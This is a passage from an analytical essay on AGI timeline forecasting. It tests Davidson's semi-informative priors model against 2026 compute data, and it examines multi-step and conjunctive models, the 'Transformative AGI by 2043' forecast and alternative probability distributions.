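Forecasts that count compute depend on predicting how much compute people will use, and by 2026 there was enough data to check Davidson's prediction. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If compute became a hundred times cheaper and spending rose from $4.6 million to $100 million, the largest training run of 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

xAI came close to that figure with Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and, in July 2026, still listed it as the largest known run. The conservative path from GPT-3 to 2036 contains 772 trials, each a 1% increase in training compute. By the release of Grok 4, five years into the sixteen-year path, 746 of them (about 97%) had taken place.

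Spending explains most of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate for the cost of Grok 4 is $490 million, nearly five times the $100 million that Davidson's conservative path allowed for 2036. Spending had grown about 107-fold since GPT-3, and each dollar bought about 16 times as much compute. This split is rough because the two cost estimates may not include the same things. Davidson called $100 million conservative because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. But even his aggressive path implies growth of only about 2.5 times a year, while Epoch AI puts the actual growth for leading language models since 2020 at about five times a year.

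Compute estimates for individual models are uncertain because developers publish little about their training. Epoch AI marks many of its estimates as speculative, including 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise estimates. If Grok 4 had used only half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, 88% of the conservative path would still have been covered by mid-2025.

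There is little sign of a larger run since then. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the physical resources behind computing, gives a rough estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the leading runs of 2026, which is less than Grok 4 used. A developer may have trained something larger without disclosing it, since the capacity exists. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one Microsoft site could do around 70 GPT-4-scale runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. If GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a single run of that length there could use nearly three times as much compute as Grok 4.

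The extra failures affect the forecast much less than the assumption about future compute does. The table below uses a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start in 1956, and counts five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of research. It assumes that no system so far meets Davidson's definition of AGI. The first three rows use his spending levels for 2036, and his overall forecast of 8% is based on the $1 billion level. The last row uses the lowest of three scenarios for 2035 in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

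| Largest run by the end of the period | Chance of AGI, counting from GPT-3 | Chance of AGI, counting from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ($100 million) | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP ($1 billion) | 8.8% | 2.3% |
| 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP ($100 billion) | 12% | 6.1% |
| 2.5 × 10³¹ FLOP | 15% | 8.9% |

The top row shows that training runs no larger than Grok 4 accounted for 6.7 percentage points of the conservative forecast's 6.9% for 2036, so almost none of that probability remained by the summer of 2025. AGI's failure to arrive by then is hardly evidence against the model, because its probability under the model was 93%. The 746 failures lower the estimated chance of success in the next trial by only about 7% of its value.

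A forecaster updating the model in 2026 would have no reason to keep a ceiling of $100 million, which developers had already passed. Her answer would depend on how much further she expected the compute record to rise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, compute per leading model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without hitting fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy. If the record grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 onwards, it would pass the end of Davidson's aggressive path by early 2030. The model would then give AGI about a 1.4% chance of arriving in the first year of that growth, compared with about 0.3% in the calendar-year version.

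The compute version gives AGI no chance in a year when nobody breaks the record for the largest training run, however much other research takes place. This flaw mattered little while each leading model was much larger than the last. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than its predecessor, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of initial training to continue the pattern. OpenAI didn't continue it. If Grok 4 was still the largest run a year after its release, the compute version counts no trials for that year.

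Developers were still using plenty of compute. Research and development takes up most of AI companies' spending on compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and better algorithms have historically improved performance two to six times a year. Neither counts as a trial unless it leads to a record run. Counting total compute, as Davidson originally wanted to, would avoid part of the problem, and the total has become easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). A forecaster would still have to reconstruct the totals back to her start-time. Davidson also proposes, as future work, a trial defined by labour and compute combined, so that a year in which only one of them grows would still count.

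## When several steps must succeed

Measuring trials in research or compute instead of years gives more weight to years with more of either, but a constant chance per trial still allows the first trial to produce AGI. The most natural objection is that the first trial could not have succeeded. If AGI needs several separate achievements, success was nearly impossible in 1957, when researchers had none of them, and became more likely as fewer remained.

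### A project with two steps

Suppose a project has two steps, and researchers can't start the second until they have finished the first. Each year they have a known chance p of finishing the step they are working on, and they never finish both in the same year. After n years, the probability that they have finished neither step is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that they have finished exactly one is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, since they could have finished it in any of the n years.

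They can complete the project next year only if they have already finished one step. The hazard is therefore p times the probability that they have, given that the project is still incomplete. After cancelling (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ from top and bottom, this is

np²/(1 − p + np).

The hazard starts at zero and rises towards p as n grows. If p is 1/50, the hazard is 0.34% after 10 years and 1.13% after 64. The chance of finishing the current step is 2% throughout. The hazard rises because the researchers become more likely to be on the last step, with a probability of 17% after 10 years and 57% after 64.

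This project takes 100 years on average, and so does a one-step project with a constant 1% chance per year. The two-step project has a lower hazard than the one-step project for the first 49 years and a higher hazard after that. AI research was 64 years old when Davidson made his forecast, so a forecaster who switches from one step to two doesn't necessarily get a lower probability for 2036.

### Davidson's conjunctive model

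Davidson tests the objection with a conjunctive model, in which AGI needs several independent achievements that can come in any order. These might be capabilities, such as driving, teaching and consulting, or breakthroughs, such as good memory and the ability to learn from few examples. Each achievement has its own constant, unknown chance of happening per year. For simplicity, he gives them all the same first-trial probability, a 1956 start date and one virtual success.

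The chance that a single achievement arrives within Y years is Y/(V + Y), where V is the number of virtual failures. The chance that all k of them arrive within Y years is

[Y/(V + Y)]ᵏ.

If V stayed at 299, each extra achievement would make AGI less likely by any given date. Davidson thinks that would count the same difficulty twice. He had already chosen a first-trial probability as low as 1/300 partly because AGI seems to require many things at once, and the past projects he compared it with probably did too. He therefore keeps the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at the simple model's 25% and raises each achievement's first-trial probability to match. With two achievements, each needs about a 50% chance of arriving within a century, or a first-trial probability of about 1/100. With ten, he puts the first-trial probability at 1/17.

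With two achievements, the chance of AGI in 1957 drops from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 10,000. Because the total probability for the century is fixed, a lower chance in the early decades means a higher one later. The hazard overtakes the simple model's after 25 to 50 years, and Davidson finds that even 1,000 achievements don't delay the crossover beyond 50 years.

For two achievements, the formula gives a 15.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2020 and 19.8% by the end of 2036. A forecaster who knows that AGI didn't arrive by 2020 divides the difference, 4.5 points, by the 84.8% chance of no AGI by then, and gets 5.3%. Davidson's own figure is 5.4%. He repeats the exercise for other first-trial probabilities, each time matching the simple model's 100-year figure:

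| First-trial probability in the simple model | 1/50 | 1/300 | 1/1000 | 1/3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036, one achievement | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| AGI by 2036, two achievements | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| AGI by 2036, 100 achievements | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

(The drop from 0.8% to 0.7% in the last column is probably an error. The formula gives 0.7% for two achievements and 0.9% for 100.)

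So the objection holds for the 1950s, and correcting for it raises the forecast for 2036. Davidson suggests multiplying the simple forecast by a factor between 1 and 2.

### Steps in a fixed order

Davidson also tries a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the steps one after another, at most one per trial. It works like the two-step project above, except that the chance of finishing each step is unknown. He found no formula for it and ran simulations instead.

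Requiring the steps to happen in order has stronger versions of the same effects as adding achievements. A ten-step project can't finish in its first nine years, and with the 100-year probability fixed, its hazard takes about 50 years to overtake the simple model's. After that, the two hazards stay within a factor of about two of each other. With more steps, the hazard stays low for longer and then rises more.

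A forecaster could add enough steps to make success before 2020 practically impossible, which would also justify a very low forecast for 2036. Davidson doesn't think anyone in 1956 could reasonably have been that confident about the number of steps. The hermit in his thought experiment knows that AGI is hard, but he hasn't been told how many successive discoveries it takes.

### Why the forecasts stay close

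These results depend on Davidson's choice to fix the probability of AGI within 100 years and his assumption that the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain.

The choice of 100 years strongly affects the forecast. At 1/300, the simple model gives AGI a 63% chance of arriving within 500 years. If a forecaster fixes that figure instead, the formula for 100 achievements gives 2.9% for 2036, below the simple model's 4.2%. With the 100-year figure fixed, the same number of achievements raised the forecast to 6.9%. Matching the models at a later date allows a much longer period of low chances, which then includes 2036.

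Davidson points out that this can lead to a very low forecast. If the simple model's first-trial probability is 1/1000, AGI needs 100 achievements, and the 500-year figure is fixed, the formula gives 0.1% for 2036 and a 0.5% chance that AGI arrives in the first hundred years of effort. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in so low a chance, given how often ambitious research has succeeded within a century. He still gives the view some weight by increasing the weight on AGI being impossible, since the two views give almost the same forecast for the next few decades.

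The effect of not knowing how many achievements remain is easiest to see when AGI requires two. After 64 years without AGI, the model gives a 56% chance that one is missing and a 44% chance that both are. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% if only one is missing and 0.8% if both are. The forecast of 5.3% is the weighted average of the two, and most of it comes from the possibility that researchers were one achievement away in 2020.

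The hermit has to use the average because he isn't allowed to know how far the field has come. Few AI forecasters are in his position. Someone who thinks today's systems still lack two or three specific abilities has evidence the model leaves out, and her forecast could be far lower.

### When the missing steps are known

Davidson works out how much lower in an appendix. He uses Laplace's rule for each achievement, so the starting estimates are as optimistic as anyone could ask. He then supposes that after 64 years of trying, researchers know exactly how many achievements are still missing. Each one has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and because he assumes independence, he multiplies:

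| Achievements still missing in 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Three missing achievements are enough to bring the forecast for 2036 below 1%. The forecast for 2120 drops much less, because a century is long enough for even hard achievements to happen.

These forecasts don't depend on how many achievements researchers have already made. In Davidson's example, a field needs 1,000 achievements and has made 997. Its chance of making the other three by 2036 is still 0.8%, the same as for a field that needs only three and has made none. If the achievements are independent, success with one isn't evidence about the difficulty of another, so the forecaster has to ignore the 997 successes and consider only the failure so far to make the other three. Davidson gives the example to show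 how "aggressive" the independence assumption is.

At the opposite extreme, suppose that all 1,000 achievements have the same yearly chance of arriving. For 997 of them to arrive within 64 years, that chance has to be about 9%. Each of the remaining three then has about a 77% chance of arriving in the next 16 years, and all three have about a 45% chance of doing so. The estimate from the same record is therefore either 0.8% or 45%, depending on whether the 997 successes are evidence about the remaining steps.

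For a real research field, the right figure is presumably somewhere between 0.8% and 45%. Researchers tend to solve the easy problems first, so the last three of 1,000 are probably harder than average, and 45% is too high. But the 997 successes also give researchers better tools and more money for the last three, so 0.8% is too low.

A link between the steps can also lower the forecast. Suppose AGI needs only three achievements, all three are missing after 64 years, and they share a single unknown yearly chance. The forecaster then has 192 failures and no successes as evidence about that chance. With Laplace's flat prior, her forecast for 2036 falls to 0.2%, from 0.8% if the steps are independent. So a sceptic who assumes independence biases the forecast downwards if she leaves out a long record of successes, but not necessarily otherwise.

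Drawing a picture from a written description involves many problems that look separate, such as anatomy, perspective and the meaning of the sentence. Someone who had multiplied a modest probability of solving each would have concluded that AI image generators were very unlikely. But the same training methods improved performance on all of these problems, so researchers didn't solve them one at a time. People disagree about what this example shows. The early generators were poor, and developers could release and improve them repeatedly, so the example is weaker evidence about tasks where a small failure has serious consequences.

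### Ten required events

Forecasters often handle several required steps more simply. They pick a deadline, list everything that has to happen before it, give each item one probability, and multiply the probabilities. They don't need trials or a prior over p.

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI. They submitted it to an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They define transformative AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and they take that cost to be $25 an hour. They consider ten events, and each probability below assumes that the events above it have happened.

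| Required by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
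| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, which matches the reported figure. The probabilities of the first five events, which are about technology and production, multiply to 1.1%. The chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is 38%.

Davidson's calendar-year model with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 5.4% for the same period, counting from the start of 2023. Part of the gap arises because Davidson's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so it doesn't require robots. Removing the robot factor would raise the product from 0.4% to 0.7%, if the other nine factors stayed the same.

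The deadline matters too. Suppose that each of the five technical events has a constant chance per year, set to give its stated probability after 20 years. The 60% for algorithms then becomes 4.5% a year. If the events are independent and nothing derails progress, the chance that all five have happened is 0.07% after 10 years, 1.1% after 20 and 9.4% after 40, almost nine times the 20-year figure. Davidson's conjunctive model shows the same slow start followed by a rise, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect much higher probabilities after 2043.

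### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics often say such forecasts commit the multiple-stage fallacy. They argue that almost anything can look unlikely if someone breaks it into enough stages, because people are reluctant to give any single stage a probability close to 100%.

There is nothing wrong with the multiplication. The probability that A, B and C all happen is always

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

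If the answer is too low, either the probabilities are too low or some of the stages aren't really required.

A common mistake is to multiply the steps' unconditional probabilities, when each probability should be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Suppose there are ten steps, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if it's hard, each has a 20% chance. Each step's unconditional chance is therefore 55%, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.25%. The correct answer is about 17%, nearly seventy times higher, because all ten steps succeed about a third of the time if the problem is easy. The correct conditional probabilities are 55% for the first step, 77% for the second and 87% for the third, and they approach 90% for later steps, because each success is evidence that the problem is easy.

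Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say they estimated each factor for a world already on its way to transformative AGI, and that several would be quite different otherwise. In such a world, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. They also expect greater risks from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, and a smaller risk from natural pandemics. Conditioning therefore raised some factors and lowered others.

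Critics asked whether they had gone far enough, since advanced AI could speed up the construction of factories and power plants. They replied in the online discussion that one can't use an AGI to build the computers needed to train it. A forecaster can only condition on its predecessors, such as narrow AI systems or AGI that is still too expensive for most work. That answer is fair for the first AGI but weaker for the robots and chips that come later, because by then a system too expensive to replace most workers could still be worth using for research.

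The learning factor depends on another factor, the arrival date of the algorithms. Sanders agreed that if the algorithms existed in 2023, the time AGIs need to learn wouldn't be an obstacle. If they arrived in 2038, only a few years would be left to train a system to do nearly every human job. The 40% is therefore an average over arrival dates, and it should be higher if the algorithms arrive early. Sanders expected real-world experience to be the bottleneck, as in self-driving cars, whose developers can't rely on simulation alone. His critic thought that thousands of copies learning in parallel would remove most of the delay.

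### Steps that aren't required

Another objection is that success in one area can make up for a shortfall in another. Better algorithms reduce the need for cheap chips, for example, and cheap chips make inefficient algorithms affordable. The critic compared the forecast to giving the sum of five random quantities a 1/32 chance of being above its average because each quantity has a 1/2 chance of being above its own. If the quantities follow bell curves, the correct probability for the sum is 1/2, since a large value in one can offset small values in the others.

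Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they chose general steps that don't commit them to a particular algorithm or design. Their one specific claim is that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on semiconductor chips powered by electricity and made in expensive factories. The critic withdrew part of the objection after noticing that the paper's estimate of running costs does allow for algorithms more efficient than the brain. But the critic was then unsure what the earlier 60% and 40% were for, if the cost estimate already covered algorithm quality.

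That question matters because multiplying overlapping factors counts the same difficulty twice. If the 60% already includes the chance that algorithms are too slow to be useful, the 16% for running costs should be higher. A forecaster can check for this by splitting a step in two. Two equal halves of the 60% step should each get about 77%. If she would give each half 60%, the step's probability drops to 36% only because she split it.

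Adding alternative routes can mislead in the opposite direction, by making success look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same missing discovery, the chance could be as low as 10%. An estimate based on many alternative routes is therefore as unreliable as one based on many required steps, unless the forecaster knows what the items have in common.

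### How much ten factors can hide

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that breaking an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities gives systematically low answers. Its author is only 75% confident of the argument and adds that even very good forecasters use the method by default. Small errors in one direction would be enough to produce this effect. Few people could say with confidence that 60% is right for robots and 70% is wrong, but adding ten percentage points to each of the ten factors, up to a maximum of 100%, raises the product almost sixfold, from 0.4% to 2.3%.

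Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any ten probabilities will almost inevitably have a small product. They invite readers to substitute their own estimates but think a product above 10% would require unreasonably high ones. For the product to reach 10%, the ten probabilities need a geometric mean of 79%, compared with 58% in their list. A product of 50% would require a geometric mean of 93%.

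Sanders argued that their forecast comes from uncertainty, since none of their factors is below 16% or above 95%, and that critics who expect AGI sooner are making the confident claims. This is only half right, because a 50% chance is a modest claim about one event, but giving 50% to each of ten events, even assuming the earlier ones happened, means odds of about 1,000 to 1 against all ten. Someone who is unsure how hard AGI is should also be unsure whether the ten steps are easy or hard as a group. In the example above, including that kind of uncertainty raised the estimate from 0.25% to 17%.

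### The ten factors in 2026

Most of the factors are still unresolved in 2026 because the deadline is 17 years away. The five derailment factors can fail at any time but can't fully succeed until 2043. More evidence is available about the 16% for running costs, the lowest and most criticized factor.

According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, software and hardware improvements together have to raise cost efficiency at least 100,000 times. The training compute that a dollar buys grew about 1.7 times a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts gains from better algorithms at two to six times a year. If both trends continued and their gains multiplied, the required improvement would take five to nine years. Counting from 2023, it would arrive between 2028 and 2032, well before the deadline.

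This rough calculation may be too optimistic. Both trends describe the cost of training a system, while the factor is about the cost of running one, and progress on tasks that AI already does well may not carry over to the rest of human work. Still, the calculation makes 16% look low. The critic had raised a similar doubt in 2023, arguing that the paper's estimates of what brains compute would make machine vision far more expensive than it is. Sanders answered that the estimates don't assume a machine has to simulate neurons precisely, and that AI was already much better than the brain at some tasks.

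There is also some evidence on the 46% for chips and power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says training compute could keep growing at current rates until around 2030. That is favourable, but it covers less than half of the period that remained in 2026, and training the largest models takes far fewer computers than doing most of the world's work would.

Even a large change to the running-cost estimate wouldn't change the paper's conclusion by much. Raising the probability of meeting the cost target from 16% to 60% would raise the product to 1.5%, and certainty would raise it to only 2.5%. A forecast of 10% or more requires disagreeing with the paper about several factors at once. That is easy to justify if the steps share a common difficulty, because evidence that one was easier than expected should then raise the probabilities of the others. Each factor needs its own evidence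 if the steps are independent once the stated conditions hold.

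## Whether another probability model would change the forecast

Requiring several steps to reach AGI changed the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, as long as the chance of AGI within the first century stayed the same. Davidson thinks almost any reasonable probability model would give a similar forecast under the same condition. He defends the constant chance per trial mainly by arguing, in an appendix, that his forecast doesn't depend on AI research actually being a series of trials.

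He starts from the probability curve that the trials produce. A forecaster in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success assigns one probability to AGI arriving in 1957, another to 1958, and so on. She could have written these numbers down directly, as her opinion about how much effort AGI takes, without mentioning trials or a per-trial probability.

The next premise is that this family of curves, the beta-geometric distributions, is flexible enough. The first-trial probability sets the curve's starting height, and the number of virtual successes sets how quickly it falls. Davidson infers that the forecast depends mainly on the forecaster's views about how hard AGI looked at the outset, how much to learn from the failures so far, and how much effort lies ahead. On this argument, if those views stayed the same, switching to another family would change the forecast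 by less than a factor of two.

He calls one version of the argument "weak" and says it isn't watertight. He spent most of the project working inside his framework and only occasionally looked for its limits.

### Doing without trials

Suppose AGI is impossible until some last prerequisite is in place, and certain as soon as it is. Every earlier year has zero chance of success, so the probability per year is not constant. A forecaster in 1956 who has no idea when the prerequisite will arrive could still reasonably use 299/(299 + Y) as the chance that it takes more than Y years. Her forecast for 2036 would be the same 4.2%.

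An online commenter on Epoch AI's guide thought it absurd to assume a constant chance of success per trial. In hindsight, the commenter argued, the earliest attempts at any invention had practically no chance, and success became almost inevitable once inventors understood the prerequisites. Another reader brought up Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as light bulb filaments, each with about the same chance of working. The commenter answered that Edison's search came near the end of a long history and was only a short part of it. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric bulb even with centuries of work, and the first patent for one came about forty years before Edison's.

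The commenter seems right that a constant chance of success per trial doesn't describe the whole effort to build a light bulb, though it may describe the search through filaments. But Davidson's defence doesn't require the chance to be constant throughout, because a forecaster who can't tell which prerequisites are missing has to spread her probability over many dates anyway.

The guide's author replied with a short version of that defence, saying that Davidson relaxes the assumption in his extensions, that the effect is small, and that the forecast depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the reference classes. The commenter then accepted trials as a rough model but argued that there is no clear-cut first trial, so it has no sensible probability, and certainly not one that bears on later trials.

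The lack of a clear first trial matters little. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years, so a forecaster can start from that judgement without considering 1957. It is harder to say whether the chance in 1957 has any bearing on the chance in 2021, and the answer depends on how other distributions behave.

Davidson admits that giving up the trials also leaves no reason to prefer beta-geometric curves over any others. His defence of them therefore depends entirely on whether other families would give similar results. When an academic reviewer asked what it meant to call the beta-geometric family adequate, he answered that a different family, with its parameters chosen in a similar way, wouldn't change the results by more than a factor of two.

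### How slowly the curve can fall

Beta-geometric curves can fall arbitrarily steeply, but they can't stay flat or rise. They fall most slowly when p is known for certain. Davidson argues that this limit is harmless because even a flat curve would give nearly the same forecast. He supports this with a table of forecasts for 2036, given no AGI by 2020. The last column below is a correction.

| First-trial probability | One virtual success | p known for certain | Same probability every year, as printed | Same probability every year, corrected |
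|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 15% | 16% | 44% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 1/500 | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

The printed 16% is the probability, as of 1956, that AGI would arrive between 2021 and 2036, with each of those 16 years given 1/100. Unlike the other forecasts, it doesn't take into account the failure to build AGI by 2020. A forecaster who gives every year 1/100 has assigned 64% to the years through 2020, which leaves 36% for later years. The next 16 years have 16 of those 36 percentage points, so the probability of AGI by 2036, given that it wasn't built by 2020, is 44%.

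If the per-trial probability doesn't fall, the forecast is five times as high as Davidson's when the first-trial probability is at the top of his preferred range. When the first-trial probability is 1/300, the forecast is 1.6 times as high as his, and his conclusion still holds.

Even the 44% forecast isn't quite a counterexample to the factor-of-two claim, because the two forecasters who give the first year a 1/100 chance disagree about more than the shape of the curve. When the field began, the one with a flat curve gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2036, and the one with a virtual success gave it 45%. If both instead give the first hundred years a 50% chance, the flat curve's forecast for 2036 is 12%, against 8.9% with the virtual success. The claim requires the forecasters to agree on the chance for the first hundred years, not just for the first year.

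Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed the report before its publication, opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining that some papers scatter their key assumptions, so the reader has to dig for them. In an ideal mathematical paper, he writes, the abstract and introduction state the assumptions, and a reader who trusts the author can skip the rest. His complaint applies here. In the published report, Davidson's summary claims that another framework wouldn't significantly change the results, but the suggestion to hold the 100-year probability fixed comes in the appendix, as another way of looking at the argument.

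### Pareto distributions

Let F(Y) be the probability, judged in 1956, that AGI arrives within Y years. Any distribution then gives the following forecast for 2036, once 64 years have passed without AGI:

[F(80) − F(64)] / [1 − F(64)].

The forecast depends only on F(64) and F(80), so the first-year probability and the shape of the distant tail affect it only if the chosen family of distributions ties them to those two values.

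The Pareto distribution is the best-known alternative in this literature, but it can also be derived from a constant per-trial probability. *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) used it to forecast when researchers will be able to see how much progress AGI still requires, rather than when AGI will arrive.

One of their justifications is Laplace's rule in continuous time. If the event has a constant hazard of λ per year, the chance of T years without it is e^(−λT). Give all values of λ equal weight, and the weight remaining after T failed years is the integral of e^(−λT) over λ, which is 1/T. After k more failures it is 1/(T + k). The chance that all k of those years fail is therefore

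T/(T + k),

a Pareto distribution. Applied to AGI itself, with 64 failed years and 16 to come, it gives 20% by 2036, practically the same as Laplace's rule.

Fallenstein and Mennen also argue from dimensional analysis. If the forecaster knows no relevant length of time except the T years that have passed, her probability for the next k years can depend only on the ratio of k to T, which leads to a power law. Davidson rejects this dependence on the ratio alone for the first years of AI research.

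### Weibull and log-normal distributions

Davidson lists eleven distributions that he thinks his framework can't approximate and that might be reasonable. But at least two of them, the Lomax and the Yule–Simon, are constant-chance distributions, and his own family of distributions becomes the Lomax when the trials are made very short. The log-normal, also on his list, is a real alternative. So is the Weibull, which he doesn't list.

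In a Weibull distribution, the hazard is proportional to a power of the time elapsed. It can grow in proportion to time (shape 2) or to the square of time (shape 3). In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Its hazard starts near zero, rises and then falls.

The table gives each distribution's forecast for 2036, given no AGI by 2020. Davidson's 1/300 implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years and a median wait of 299 years. The distributions are set to match the 25% chance in one column and the 299-year median in the other.

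| Distribution of the waiting time | 25% within 100 years | 50% within 299 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant unknown chance, one virtual success | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Exponential (constant known chance) | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Same probability every year | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Weibull, shape 2 | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| Weibull, shape 3 | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| Log-normal, wide (σ = 1.63) | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Log-normal, narrow (σ = 0.5) | 7.7% | 0.3% |

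If the chance for the century is held fixed, every forecast is within a factor of two of 4.2%, as Davidson predicted. But the narrow log-normal gives about a thirteenth of his figure when only the median is fixed.

The very low forecasts come from forecasters who were confident in 1956 that AGI would take much longer than a century. The narrow log-normal with a median of 299 years gives AGI a 1.4% chance of arriving within a hundred years, and the Weibull with shape 3 gives it 2.6%. Davidson considers such small numbers unreasonable, as he did those from the conjunctive model. Someone who disagrees with him will get a much lower forecast, but she could also get one from a constant chance by lowering the first-trial probability.

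The wide log-normal matches Davidson's curve on both the 25% figure and the median, but it gives 1957 only about 1 chance in 4,300 instead of 1 in 300. The chance in the first year can therefore be fourteen times lower while the forecast for 2036 barely changes. The commenter who raised a doubt about the first trial was right that the first year's chance has no necessary bearing on later years. This does little to weaken Davidson's case, because he only needs 1/300 to give a plausible figure for the first century, even if it is wrong for 1957.

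These families don't cover every possible curve. If no year gets more probability than the year before it, and the century gets 25%, the forecast can't exceed 6.3%. It can be arbitrarily close to zero, because a forecaster could have put nearly all of the 25% on the first few decades, which have already passed. If later years can get any amount more probability than earlier ones, she could put the whole 25% on the years from 2021 to 2036 and get a forecast of 25%. Davidson excludes such curves because nothing known in 1956 singled out those years. His factor of two therefore applies to smooth, spread-out curves, which suit a forecaster who knows very little.

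### Spreading the probability over compute

Davidson claims to know more in one of his four versions of the compute forecast, the log-uniform one. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between his two biological limits, 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, so each tenfold increase in that range gets 4%. He keeps the remaining 20% for amounts beyond 10⁴¹.

GPT-3 had covered about 2.5 of the 20 steps by 2020, which leaves 90% of the probability. On the conservative path, with $100 million spent on the largest run, compute grows by another 3.3 steps by 2036. Those steps hold 13.3% of the probability, and dividing by 90% gives a forecast of 15%. The aggressive path, with $100 billion, covers another 6.3 steps. Davidson gives 29% for it in one table and 28% in another, and 28% fits the arithmetic better.

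His central compute model, with a constant chance and a start in 1956, gives about 7% and 12%. The forecast has doubled, and it is tempting to credit the rising hazard. But the log-uniform version also starts counting later and is more confident of success by 10⁴¹ FLOP. Changing one thing at a time separates these effects:

| Model | $100 million by 2036 | $100 billion by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance, counting from $1 of compute in 1956 | 6.9% | 12% |
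| Constant chance, same virtual failures, counting from 10²¹ FLOP | 10% | 18% |
| Constant chance from 10²¹ FLOP, 50% by 10⁴¹ | 13% | 22% |
| Constant chance from 10²¹ FLOP, 80% by 10⁴¹ | 31% | 46% |
| Log-uniform from 10²¹ FLOP, 50% by 10⁴¹ | 8.9% | 17% |
| Log-uniform from 10²¹ FLOP, 80% by 10⁴¹ | 15% | 28% |

The late start alone raises the conservative forecast from 6.9% to 10%. Most of the remaining increase comes from greater confidence that AGI will be developed by 10⁴¹ FLOP, since the central model with a late start gives only a 42% chance of that.

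Replacing the constant chance with the log-uniform distribution, whose hazard rises, lowers the forecast. If both models give 80% by 10⁴¹ FLOP, the conservative figure falls from 31% to 15%. If both give 50%, it falls from 13% to 8.9%. This happens because a rising hazard is highest near the end of this range of compute, and 2036 comes early, only about six steps into the twenty on the conservative path.

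The two 80% models use the same twenty chances of success in opposite orders. With a constant unknown chance, the first tenfold increase has a 1/6 chance of success, and this falls to 1/25 for the twentieth if all the others have failed. In the log-uniform model, the chance rises from 1/25 to 1/6. The chance that all twenty fail is therefore the same in both models. On the conservative path, the choice of distribution still changes the forecast by a factor of two, even though the start, the end-point and the confidence in it are the same, so this case is at the limit of Davidson's general claim.

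Failure also moves the two distributions' forecasts in opposite directions. After GPT-3, the chance that the next tenfold increase in training compute would produce AGI was 4.4% under the log-uniform model and 4.3% under Davidson's constant-chance version with 50% by 10⁴¹. If training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and didn't produce AGI, those chances become 5.2% and 3.7%. The log-uniform chance rises because fewer steps remain before a known limit, while the other falls because the failures are evidence that the task is hard.

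### When the forecaster has an end-point

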